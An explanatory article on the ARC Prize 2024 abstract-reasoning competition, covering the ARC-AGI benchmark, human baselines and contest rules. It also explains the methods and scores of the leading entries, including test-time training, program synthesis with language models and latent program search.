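# The ARC Prize 2024 competition: results, methods and the December 2024 technical report

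## The benchmark, the 85% target and the rules of the 2024 contest

ARC Prize 2024 was a public artificial intelligence competition in which entrants wrote programs to solve small visual puzzles that neither they nor their programs had seen before. The organisers offered $600,000 to the first team that got 85% of the puzzles right and released its code. The contest ran from 11 June to 10 November 2024 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Nobody reached 85%, and the best entry that qualified for a prize scored 53.5%. In December the organisers published a technical report on the results and methods.

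The puzzles come from a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which researchers compare AI systems. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. People later called it ARC-AGI, after "artificial general intelligence", and then ARC-AGI-1 once it had a successor. Chollet argues in that paper that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce the skill with enough training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills from little experience, so he needed puzzles nobody could practise for. Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, put up $1 million and ran the 2024 contest with Chollet.

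### What a task looks like

Each task consists of a few demonstration pairs, usually about three, and at least one test input. A demonstration pair is an input grid and its correct output grid. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, shown to people as colours and given to programs as the digits 0 to 9. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs, then build the output grid for each test input, including its height and width. An output with even one wrong cell counts as wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts per test input, and the 2024 contest allowed two.

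ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the contest, illustrates the format with a simple example. A 2-by-2 grid with three 0s and one 4 becomes four 4s, and another with three 0s and one 6 becomes four 6s. The test grid has a single 8, so the answer is four 8s.

Real tasks, such as public task 0ca9ddb6, take more thought. Its grids are nine by nine and almost entirely black. The first input contains one red cell and one blue cell. Both stay in place in the output, but the red cell now has four yellow cells touching its corners, and the blue cell has four orange cells touching its sides. Another demonstration pair includes a light blue cell that gains no neighbours, which rules out the guess that every coloured cell gets four. Once a solver has worked out the rule, applying it to the test input is simple: copy the grid, put yellow in the four cells diagonal to each red cell, put orange above, below,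 left and right of each blue cell, and leave other colours alone.

Chollet restricted the tasks to what psychologists call core knowledge, which small children already have: objects hold together and persist, some groups have more members than others, and shapes can touch, line up or mirror each other. Solving the tasks requires no language and no other facts about the world.

A solver using induction, also known as program synthesis, would write the red-and-blue rule as a short program, check it against the demonstration pairs and then run it on the test input. In transduction, a model takes in the demonstration pairs and the test input and predicts the output grid directly, without writing a program. Many entrants in 2024 used language models for one or the other. These are neural networks that learn to predict text, and they can be applied to ARC because a grid of digits can be treated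 as text. Teams usually fine-tuned these models, which means they took a model that was already trained and trained it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, in this case ARC tasks.

### Four sets of tasks and one score

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks. Anyone can download 800 of them with their answers. These are split into a training set of 400 and a harder public evaluation set of 400, which researchers use to test their own systems. The other 200 are unpublished. The private evaluation set, 100 tasks, determined the Kaggle scores. ARC Prize limits access to it to a few trusted parties, and entrants upload a program and receive a score without seeing the tasks. The organisers added the semi-private evaluation set, another 100 tasks, in mid-2024 to test systems that call commercial AI models. It is only semi-private because testing these systems means sending the tasks to another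 company's servers.

The secrecy is needed because language models learn from huge amounts of public text, including code on GitHub, where the answers to the public evaluation set and example programs from past contests are posted. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* also reports a gap between evaluation sets that the organisers had meant to be equally hard. When they re-ran the program that won the 2020 contest, it scored 39% on the public evaluation set and 17% on the semi-private one. They could not say whether the cause was contamination, overfitting, small samples or easier puzzles in the public set. Scores on different sets should therefore not be treated as interchangeable.

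An entry can score 53.5% on 100 tasks because some tasks have more than one test input and the contests give partial credit. In the public evaluation set, 19 of the 400 tasks have more than one. Under Chollet's 2019 rule, a solver had to get every test input right to earn the task. In the rules for a successor contest, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a program makes two predictions for each test input, an exact match by either one counts, and the final score is an average over test outputs. Solving one of a task's two test inputs is worth half a task, so 53 complete tasks and one half would give 53.5%.

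### Human scores, and where 85% falls

At launch the organisers told entrants that "Humans easily score 85%", as quoted in Good Judgment Open's forecasting question about the contest, *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024). About a day later, in an update on 12 June, ARC Prize (2024) admitted that it had wrongly equated the 85% target with average human performance on the public evaluation set. The published human data covered only the easier training set. The organisers had considered targets as high as 95 to 100%, and they now called 85% a "somewhat arbitrary" figure, high enough to count the benchmark as solved but low enough to allow for flaws in it.

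That human data came from a 2021 New York University study that tested online workers on 40 training tasks. A larger study from the same university, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), appeared in September 2024, three months into the contest. The researchers recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and about ten people tried each of the 800 public tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who tried the hidden private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

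| Score | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 98.8% | Share of public evaluation tasks that at least one of about ten workers solved, three attempts | LeGris and colleagues |
| 97% and 98% | Two individual testers, private tasks | Chollet and colleagues |
| **85%** | **Grand prize target** | |
| 83.8% | Average worker, 40 training tasks (2021 study) | LeGris and colleagues |
| 76.2% | Average worker, all 400 training tasks, three attempts | LeGris and colleagues |
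| 64.2% | Average worker, public evaluation tasks, three attempts | LeGris and colleagues |
| 60.2% | Average worker, public evaluation tasks, two attempts | LeGris and colleagues |

The 98.8% figure means that almost every task can be solved by an ordinary person. No individual in the study scored 98.8% on the whole set, since each worker saw only a handful of tasks. The 60.2% figure is the closest estimate of how a random person would do under the contest's rules, but it is uncertain. Workers got $10 and the chance of a $1 bonus, and about a quarter of those on the evaluation tasks left before finishing. Depending on how the missing answers are filled in, the three-attempt average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%. Results also varied widely between people. About a third solved every evaluation task they tried, and one in six solved none.

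The 85% target is well above the average online worker's score and well below the scores of two people who were probably good at such tasks. Chollet and colleagues later listed the lack of a proper human baseline for the hidden tasks among the benchmark's weaknesses. The target seems most fairly read as the level of a capable, attentive person, a harder goal than the launch slogan implied.

### Scores before 2024, and the claim that progress had stalled

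Kaggle hosted the first ARC contest in 2020, with $20,000 in prizes. The winner, icecuber, scored 20% on the private evaluation set with a program that searched through combinations of ready-made grid operations. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, scored 0%. Two more contests followed in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes, and by the end of 2023 the best score had risen only to 33% or 34% (the organisers have used both figures). Over roughly the same period, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but with little special prompting the new models still did poorly. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9% on the public evaluation set and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21%, and both did worse on the semi-private set.

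Chollet and Knoop concluded from this that, in the words of the banner on ARC Prize's homepage, "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." The homepage also described the direction of mainstream research as a dead end. Knoop explained the argument at more length four weeks after the launch, in *The ARC Prize*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said AI systems were reaching human level on other benchmarks faster and faster, while progress on this one was slowing down. He attributed the difference to memorisation. Engineers had built programs that beat people at chess, Go and poker, but each new game required new algorithms and new data, whereas a person can become decent at an unfamiliar card game in an afternoon.

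Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, disagreed. After three years of heavy use, he thought the models' progress in reasoning was unmistakable, though he granted that their trouble with these puzzles was meaningful. Scores may also have risen slowly because few people were trying. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, remarks that most people in AI had barely heard of ARC before the prize. Mitchell, a computer scientist who admires the benchmark, also doubted that solving it would be a sure route to general intelligence. Nearly flat scores on a test that most of the field ignored are fairly weak evidence that the field had stalled, but decent evidence that making language models bigger had not, on its own, taught them to do these puzzles.

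A contest with real money could at least remove the neglect.

### The rules and the money

A Kaggle entry had 12 hours to attempt the 100 private tasks, or about seven minutes per task, on one P100, an Nvidia graphics processor from 2016. Earlier entrants had five hours on a weaker chip. Programs had no internet access, so they could not use GPT-4o, Claude or any other model that runs on a company's servers. Entrants could use models they could download and package with their code, such as Meta's Llama 3. The organisers first allowed each team five submissions a day, then cut the limit to three to discourage teams from tuning their programs to the hidden tasks, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 2* (2024).

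The limit on computing drew the most complaints at launch. ARC Prize replied that Kaggle's hardware costs money, and that with enough computers a team could try every combination of simple grid operations until one fitted. Such a win would prove little under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is about efficiency. Mitchell had a similar worry about search, and compared it to chess programs that win by looking further ahead than people do, without understanding a position the way a good player does. The ban on internet access was meant to prevent cheating and leaks. The two rules also kept the strongest AI systems of the day out of the main contest, so its scores did not measure what those systems could do.

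To collect any prize, a team first had to put its methods and code in the public domain. Knoop and Chollet believed that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best work, and they wanted the prize to encourage open publication. If someone beat the benchmark in private, the contest would continue until someone reproduced the result openly. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but received no prize because it did not release its code.

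Accounts of the contest disagree about the size of the grand prize because the organisers raised it partway through. Coverage from the summer of 2024, including Mitchell's essay and the podcast with Knoop, puts it at $500,000. By the autumn ARC Prize's homepage listed $600,000, and it was still that when the contest closed. The homepage also listed $125,000 in progress prizes, which did not depend on anyone reaching 85%. According to ARC Prize's published results, $50,000 of that went to the five best eligible entries, including $25,000 for first place, and $75,000 went to the three best papers, including $50,000 for the winner. The other items listed were $150,000 for a second leaderboard, $75,000 for improving the benchmark and $75,000 for events.

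That second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, allowed entrants to use the internet and commercial models, which the Kaggle rules prohibited. They could also use as much computing as they liked within a limit of $10,000 in model fees, about a thousand times the roughly $10 worth of computing used by a Kaggle entry. ARC-AGI-Pub offered no prizes, but it had a $150,000 fund for verification. When an entry beat the previous best by at least one percentage point, the organisers re-ran it and refunded up to $2,500 of the fees. The headline score came from the public evaluation set, whose answers are online, so the organisers also ran each system on the semi-private tasks to check whether it scored as well on puzzles it could not have seen.

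## June to November 2024: test-time training and the top scores

When ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners in December, it counted 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries. That is slightly fewer than the 1,451 teams and 19,423 entries in ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024), which came out the day after the contest closed. These were the top scores on the private evaluation set:

| Place | Team | Score | Prize |
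|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | MindsAI | 55.5% | None |
| 1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| 2 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| 3 | alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| 4 | William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| 5 | PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

alijs reached 40% by brute-force program search, essentially icecuber's approach from 2020, so an old method was still good enough for third place. The two teams above 50% used language models that predict the output grid directly (transduction). Before answering, they retrained those models on the demonstration pairs of the hidden tasks.

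### How test-time training works

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training normally ends before anyone uses the model. A user can put solved examples in the prompt, but the weights stay the same. Test-time training (TTT) adjusts them again, briefly, for the task at hand. The obvious problem is that an ARC task has only about three solved examples, far too few to train a neural network in the ordinary way. The usual recipe gets around this by manufacturing more:

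1. Before submitting, the team fine-tunes a language model on a large collection of ARC-like puzzles, so that it picks up the format and the kinds of rule that tend to appear.
2. On Kaggle, the program takes a hidden task and holds out one demonstration pair. The other pairs serve as the examples and the held-out pair as the test, except that this test has a known answer. Holding out each pair in turn makes three practice tasks from three pairs.
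3. The program then makes extra versions by augmentation. There are eight ways to rotate and reflect a square grid, counting the one that leaves it alone, so three practice tasks become 24. Swapping the order of the two remaining examples doubles that to 48. Recolouring adds far more, since there are 362,880 ways to shuffle nine colours while black stays black.
4. The program fine-tunes the model on a sample of these practice tasks.
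5. The retrained model predicts the output for the real test input several times, with the task rotated, reflected or recoloured differently each time.
6. The program undoes each transformation, so that all the predictions are in the original orientation and colours, and submits the two grids that got the most votes.

Many teams did the fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. One layer of a model might contain a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA expresses the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 64 and 64 by 4,096, which together hold about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. Training fewer numbers saves time and memory, and the program can discard the adapter before the next task.

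Test-time training gives the program only information that a human solver would also have. The demonstration pairs come with the task, and the test output stays hidden throughout.

### MindsAI's lead, and why it won nothing

Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman were using this method before ARC Prize existed. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), they report that an early version won the 2023 contest. In 2024 they competed as MindsAI with Michael Hodel, who had written programs that generate endless new examples of the 400 public training tasks.

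MindsAI led from early on. Eleven days after the launch it had 39%, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1*. In July it became the first team to pass 40%, scoring 41% (*Community Newsletter 3*), and by 2 August it had 43% (*Community Newsletter 5*, 2024). At the end of August, only four teams were above 30% (*Community Newsletter 6*, 2024). MindsAI finished on 55.5%; the record before the contest was 33%.

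Cole and Osman built their system on LongT5, a language model that can relate every part of a puzzle to every other part while reading it. Most chatbots use models that relate each symbol only to those before it, and models of that kind did substantially worse in the team's tests. MindsAI also retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA. The paper gives scores on the private tasks for three sizes of model, with parts of the method switched off:

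| Model | Prediction only | With augmentation and voting | With test-time training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base size, all training data | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large, about a tenth of the data | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| Small, about a tenth of the data | 0 | 5 | 12 |

The large model scored higher than the base model without test-time training, but the base model scored much higher with it. Cole and Osman take this as evidence that extensive earlier training on ARC-like puzzles makes test-time training more effective. The two models differ in size as well as in earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either, but it suggests that test-time training builds on earlier training and can't replace it.

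Cole and Osman also offer an explanation for why retraining helps. Suppose the rule is to pick the colour of the line that crosses no others, and in the first examples that line is also the thinnest. A solver that settles on "thinnest line" will look for the wrong feature in the rest of the puzzle. It needs to re-examine the grids in a different way, and according to Cole and Osman, changing the weights lets the model do this. They add that practice on the task makes the model more accurate, because a model that has found the right rule may still get a cell or two wrong. Since one wrong cell fails the whole grid, this could matter a lot.

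MindsAI had until 24 November to publish its code and chose not to. ARC Prize said the prize's incentives were "not quite compatible" with well-funded research teams. This explanation came from the organisers rather than MindsAI, but it is plausible. First prize was $25,000, which is not much in return for publishing the method a team's advantage depends on, and by 2025 MindsAI was the core research team of a company, Tufa Labs.

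MindsAI had, however, described the main ideas of its method in interviews, and Barbadillo writes in *Solution Summary* that he replicated the results using those ideas and some educated guesses. Test-time training raised the number of tasks one of his models solved from 11 to 33. MindsAI came third in the 2025 contest, whose winning entries are all open-source, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

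Cole and Osman give their best 2024 score on the private tasks as 58%, but the official figure is 55.5%. The 58% might come from a run that finished after the deadline, as a higher score by the ARChitects did.

### The ARChitects' system

The ARChitects were Daniel Franzen and Jan Disselhoff of Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz and David Hartmann of the computing company Lambda. *The LLM ARChitect* describes their winning entry. They started from Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base, an Nvidia language model with 8 billion weights, after finding that it did much better than a 3-billion-weight version of Llama. Kaggle let them use two T4 processors, each with 16 gigabytes of memory, instead of the single P100. At the usual two bytes per weight, the model alone would have filled one T4's memory, so they stored each weight in half a byte.

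They also changed how the model reads puzzles. Language models break text into tokens, chunks that can be whole words or several digits. If "000" is one token and "00" another, a row of black cells is split into chunks of different lengths. The team cut the model's vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64 and gave every cell its own token.

The model that earned the 53.5% trained on about 368,000 puzzles:

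- 294,400 came from Re-ARC, Hodel's generators for the public training tasks. The ARChitects' main source of practice was therefore the published work of a member of the team they were chasing.
- 51,200 were augmented versions of the 400 public evaluation tasks.
- 22,528 were augmented versions of the 176 tasks in ConceptARC, a similar collection organised by concept.

A later model also trained on 200,000 puzzles that other researchers had generated with language models. It scored 56.5%, higher than MindsAI's official score, but the run finished after the deadline.

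On Kaggle, the program split the hidden tasks in half, one half per processor, and retrained a copy of the model on each half. This took roughly five hours and 20 minutes of the 12 hours allowed. Retraining separately for each task gave a slightly better score, but the team decided it wasn't worth the time.

#### Finding the likely answers

The retrained model writes an answer one symbol at a time. At each step it gives every possible next symbol a probability, and the probability of a whole grid is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. The simplest method is to take the likeliest symbol every time, but this yields only one grid, and one wrong symbol can ruin it. Drawing symbols at random according to these probabilities gives more variety but can miss good answers. For example, a grid with a 10% probability has about a 35% chance of not appearing in ten attempts.

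The ARChitects used a depth-first search. The program extends one sequence of symbols until its probability falls below a cut-off, then backs up to the last choice and tries another symbol. Adding symbols can never make a sequence more probable, so an abandoned sequence could not have led to a grid above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, the search finds every grid with a probability above 10%. There can be at most nine of these, because the probabilities of all possible grids add up to no more than 1. The program repeated the search on up to 16 augmented versions, or views, of each task and pooled the results.

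#### Choosing between them

With only two guesses to submit, the program still had to pick from the pool. It transformed each candidate to match several views of the task, computed the model's probability for it in each view, and multiplied these together. (In practice it added logarithms, which gives the same ranking.)

Suppose there are two candidate answers and three views of the puzzle. Answer A has probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, with a product of 0.06. Answer B has probabilities of 0.7, 0.05 and 0.2, with a product of 0.007. A is selected because its product is higher, even though B has the highest single probability. The idea is that a correct answer should stay plausible when the puzzle is rotated, whereas a mistake often depends on the order in which the model wrote the cells.

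Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) tested this in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, using an improved version of the system on the public evaluation set. Selecting from the same candidates, the system solved 63.5% of tasks by choosing the highest single probability, 66.6% by averaging the probabilities, and 71.6% by multiplying them.

They also offer a proof. Let P be the true probabilities of the possible answers and Pⱼ the model's probabilities in view j. Multiply the Pⱼ across all m views, take the m-th root, and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1. Call these combined probabilities Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, with lower being better. Then:

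KL(P, Q) = the average of KL(P, Pⱼ) over all views + log Z

Z is never more than 1, so log Z is zero or negative, and Q is at least as close to the truth as the views are on average. The more the views disagree, the greater the improvement. However, plain averaging also does at least as well as the average view, so the case for multiplying instead comes from the experiment, not the proof.

The 2025 paper also measures how much each part of the system adds on the public evaluation set:

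| System | 8-billion-weight model | 3-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuning only | 18.3% | 14.9% |
| Adding test-time training | 44.5% | 40.9% |
| Adding predictions from 16 views | 62.5% | 52.9% |
| Adding choice by product | 67.6% | 59.5% |
| Adding depth-first search | 71.6% | 61.4% |

Test-time training produces the largest single gain for both models. It adds 26 points to the larger model's score, about half of the total improvement, and the later steps together add another 27. This version retrained separately for each task, taking 51 seconds on a gaming graphics card, and the full process cost about two cents per task. The team used only Re-ARC for initial training, to avoid puzzles that might resemble the evaluation tasks.

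These percentages overstate how well the method did on the private set. In the 2024 paper, Franzen and colleagues solved 72.5 of 100 public evaluation tasks that they had kept out of training. The prize entry was trained on all 400 public evaluation tasks but scored only 53.5% on the private set.

### Testing the method piece by piece

The clearest experiments on test-time training came from Akyürek, Damani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024). They chose 80 public evaluation tasks, 20 from each of four difficulty levels. They fine-tuned a small Llama model with 1 billion weights on synthetic puzzles, then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each task on up to 250 practice examples. Then they removed or changed one part of the method at a time.

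| Version | Tasks solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Practice only on the held-out output, ignoring the other outputs | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 |
| Practice on single pairs, without the other pairs as examples | 18 |
| No augmentation of the practice tasks | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

The paper gives the top and bottom results as 29% and 5%, but it also describes a drop of 11 tasks as 38%, which only makes sense if the full method solved 29 tasks.

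Augmentation mattered most, presumably because three practice tasks are too few to learn much from. The format of the practice tasks also made a big difference. The hold-one-out format makes the model practise working out a rule from examples, as it must on the real test, while training on single pairs teaches it to turn one particular input into one particular output. The researchers suspect that a shared adapter does worse because all ARC tasks look alike to the model, so what it learns from one task interferes with what it learns from another. The ARChitects found only a slight benefit from separate retraining, so the size of the benefit may depend on the system.

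Akyürek and colleagues also split the voting into two rounds. Their program first picks the three most common predictions within each type of transformation, then holds a second vote among those. This scored higher than a single vote over all predictions, and came close to the score the program would have had if it always picked a correct answer when its predictions included one.

On all 400 public evaluation tasks, test-time training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. The team scored 53.0% by applying its method to a stronger model of the same size from a group at Cornell. Adding the Cornell group's program-writing system raised the score to 62.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard (61.9% in the paper's text), slightly above the online workers' average of 60.2%.

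ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the combined system then scored 47.5% on the semi-private evaluation set, 15 points below its public score. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the hidden tasks differ more than the public ones from the tasks their system had practised on. They also acknowledge that they tuned their settings on 80 of the public tasks, and that Llama's original training data may have included public tasks. Either would inflate the public score, so 47.5% is probably the better guide to how the system handles new puzzles.

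Test-time training helped less outside ARC. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly text-based reasoning tests, retraining on ten examples per test raised the average score from 50.5% to 57.8%. The score on one test, which asks for the value of logical expressions, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The BIG-Bench Hard tests have no equivalent of rotating a grid, and the model could already do many of them reasonably well.

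The organisers' December technical report slightly understates how well direct-prediction systems did without test-time training, saying that none scored above 11%. ARC Prize's own results list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private set, with no retraining. Cole and Osman later reported that their large model scored 18% on the private tasks with only augmentation and voting. Even 18% is about a third of the ARChitects' score.

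## November 2024: writing a program or predicting the answer, and the prize papers

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, by Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), won the contest's largest award, the $50,000 first prize for papers. It compared the two ways of solving a task, writing a program for it and predicting the output grid directly. Its system scored only 19% in the version small enough to run on Kaggle, but ARC Prize gave its paper awards for new ideas, whatever the score. Akyürek and colleagues won $20,000 for their experiments on test-time training, and Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024) won $5,000 for *Searching Latent Program Spaces*. Five runners-up got $2,500 each.

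### One model, trained two ways

Earlier systems that wrote programs used different models and training data from those that predicted grids, so their scores could not show which method was better. Li and colleagues, from Cornell University and three other institutions, trained two copies of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on the same puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program for each puzzle (induction), and the other to output the answer grid (transduction).

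This required a large supply of puzzles with known programs. The researchers first wrote 100 "seeds" by hand, each based on one public training task. A seed contains a description in English, a function that turns an input grid into the output, and a function that generates new inputs. In one task, the input shows two maroon patterns with a blue bar between them, and the rule is to colour teal every position that is empty in both patterns. The seed's generator draws two random patterns of equal size and puts a blue bar between them, because a grid of random colours would almost never contain such a bar.

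Language models then multiplied the seeds:

1. A model reads several of the descriptions and writes a new one that mixes or alters them.
2. The software looks up seeds with similar descriptions, and a model uses them as examples while it writes code for the new puzzle.
3. The software runs the code to make the grids. It discards a puzzle if the code crashes, if the rule gives different outputs on different runs, if a grid is larger than 30 by 30, or if the rule does arithmetic on the digits that stand for colours.

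The team later wrote 60 more seeds for training tasks on which its early models did poorly, and ended up with about 400,000 puzzles. Adding seeds soon stopped improving the scores, but adding synthetic puzzles continued to help. The researchers suspect that the first hundred or so seeds introduce most of the important concepts.

Li and colleagues trained on 400,000 puzzles, which seems at odds with a benchmark about learning from a few examples. They argue that the true training data is the 160 seeds, and that the rest is computation done in advance. This is a reasonable point about human effort. But the seeds also rely on a library of ready-made functions for jobs such as extracting objects and detecting symmetries, so people supplied much of the core knowledge that a solver is expected to have. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and write that a better system would discover that knowledge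 for itself.

### Why the programs go first

A program-writing solver can check its programs against the demonstration pairs and reject those that fail. In the red-and-blue task described earlier, a program that gave every coloured cell four neighbours would fail on the pair with the light blue cell. A model that predicts the grid directly produces no rule to check, and its answer can't be compared with the correct test output, which is hidden. However, it always produces an answer, whereas a program-writing solver may find no program that fits the pairs.

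Li and colleagues therefore try programs first. If any program reproduces all the demonstration pairs, their system uses that program's output. Otherwise, it uses the predicted grid. About 9% of the programs that passed this check still gave the wrong test output. A majority vote would remove about half of these errors, because they came from tasks where most of the passing programs were right.

A second solver adds only the tasks that the first one misses. Suppose two solvers each solve 40 out of 100 tasks. If they solve the same 40, combining them gains nothing. If they have 25 in common, each solves 15 that the other misses, and together they solve 25 + 15 + 15 = 55.

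These are the results for the real system, with two attempts per test input:

| Version and test set | Program writer | Grid predictor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seeds, puzzles by GPT-4o mini; public evaluation set | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100 seeds, puzzle descriptions by GPT-4; public evaluation set | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| All training data, plus test-time training for the grid predictor; public evaluation set | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
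| Small version for Kaggle; public evaluation set | 14% | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Small version for Kaggle; private evaluation set | 4% | 18% | 19% |

Li and colleagues report that most tasks solved by one method were not solved by the other. This fits the top row, where the scores imply an overlap of about 5 points (11.1 + 13.5 − 19.5). But it doesn't fit the full-size system, where the same calculation gives an overlap of about 24 points, more than half of either solver's score. The true overlap may be slightly smaller, because the combined system sometimes submits a bad program's output when the predicted grid was right. Still, the two methods seem to differ less as they improve. Li and colleagues note that, in theory, unlimited training data should make the difference disappear.

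Luck alone doesn't explain the remaining difference. The team trained many models from different random starting points, and each model tended to solve the same tasks as others using its method, whether that was writing programs or predicting grids. The team also compared the two methods on each concept in ConceptARC. Programs did better at counting, while direct prediction did better at judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. A programmer would expect roughly this, since counting cells takes one line of Python but "looks more horizontal" is awkward to define. Programs also have an advantage when a task chains several rules together.

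Both methods had difficulty with different tasks than people did. All the models beat the average person on the 20% of public evaluation tasks that people found hardest, and all did worse than the average person on the easiest 20%.

The Kaggle version dropped test-time training and generated only a few hundred programs per task, compared with 20,000 in the full version. On the private tasks, adding programs to the predicted grids raised the score by one point. The first-prize idea therefore helped very little under the contest's computing limits, at least in this form. Li and colleagues conclude that a smarter program search would help, since theirs did well only with a lot of computing power.

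### Thousands of programs from a commercial model

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked GPT-4o to write programs without training it. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes giving the model each task as images and several kinds of text, along with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs per task. The software picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o their output on the demonstration pairs, and asked for corrections, which yielded about 3,000 more programs. It then chose the answer by a vote among the programs that reproduced every pair.

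On 100 public evaluation tasks, this method solved 50% with three attempts and 48% with two. Without the corrections it solved 37%, and Greenblatt estimated that matching the full result with fresh programs alone would take 100,000 programs per task. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. GPT-4o also read images of the grids poorly, and could not identify the colours at all in grids larger than 12 by 12. Greenblatt wrote in the comments on *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that the project took about $40,000 and six days of work in total.

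Chollet had argued that language models retrieve memorised patterns and learn nothing new while answering. Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that picking the best of several thousand programs can only work if the right one is among the model's more likely guesses, because random Python programs would almost never fit the demonstration pairs. He concluded that GPT-4o must be learning something about the rule from those pairs. His argument seems right to the extent that the public tasks weren't in GPT-4o's training data, and the later result on unpublished tasks makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

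Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, objected that this approach is inefficient. They calculated that reaching 85% this way would take more than 100 million programs per task, whereas a person thinks of a couple of possible rules and checks them. Greenblatt's own trend gives a lower but still large figure of about 34 million, because going from 43% to 85% at three percentage points per doubling takes 14 doublings from 2,048 programs. Greenblatt's claim that the model learns something is compatible with Knoop and Chollet's claim that it learns very inefficiently.

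Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, credits Greenblatt's post as the inspiration for his system in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. The system asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Python functions, scored them on the demonstration pairs, and had Claude write variations on the best ones over several generations. It also kept some dissimilar candidates so that an early, nearly correct function would not crowd out a different idea. ARC Prize reports that the system wrote at most 500 functions per task, about a quarter of the number in Greenblatt's leaderboard entry, and scored ten points higher. Improving partly correct programs seems to be more efficient than starting afresh, as Greenblatt's corrections had also suggested, although Claude was a stronger model than the one Greenblatt used.

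These were the scores on ARC-AGI-Pub, the leaderboard that allowed commercial models, at the end of the contest:

| Entry | Method | Semi-private set | Public set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman | Programs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved over generations | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| MIT and Cornell | Programs and predicted grids, with test-time training | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| Greenblatt | 2,048 programs per task by GPT-4o | 43% | 42% |
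| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Model alone | 18% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model alone | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | Model alone | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | Model alone | 4.5% | 8% |

Writing and testing programs raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% and Claude's from 14% to 53.6%, without changing either model's weights. Greenblatt's entry did as well on the hidden tasks as on the public ones, unlike the MIT and Cornell entry. Greenblatt's side guessed that rival systems had been tuned too closely to the public tasks.

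### Searching for numbers instead of code

Macfarlane and Bonnet's system, the Latent Program Network, represents the rule of a task as a list of numbers, z, without writing code or retraining a model. One neural network, the encoder, estimates z from a demonstration pair. Another, the decoder, produces an output grid from z and an input grid. Changing z changes the output for the same input grid, so z acts as a program that the decoder runs.

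The encoder's guess is often poor when the rule is unfamiliar, so the system improves it before answering. It averages the guesses from all the demonstration pairs to get a starting point, and then looks for a z that makes the known outputs as probable as possible:

score(z) = log p(y₁ | x₁, z) + log p(y₂ | x₂, z) + … + log p(yₙ | xₙ, z)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of demonstration pair i, and p is the probability the decoder assigns to the correct output. Because the decoder is a neural network, the system can calculate which direction to move each number in z to raise the score. It takes small steps in those directions, keeps the best z it finds and applies it to the test input.

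Test-time training adjusts the model's weights in a similar way, but the Latent Program Network adjusts only z, which takes less computing. It can also check a candidate rule against the demonstration pairs, much as a system that writes programs can. However, small steps can lead to a z that is better than its neighbours but still wrong, so a good first guess matters. Macfarlane and Bonnet found that switching on the search doubled the system's performance on tasks unlike those in its training.

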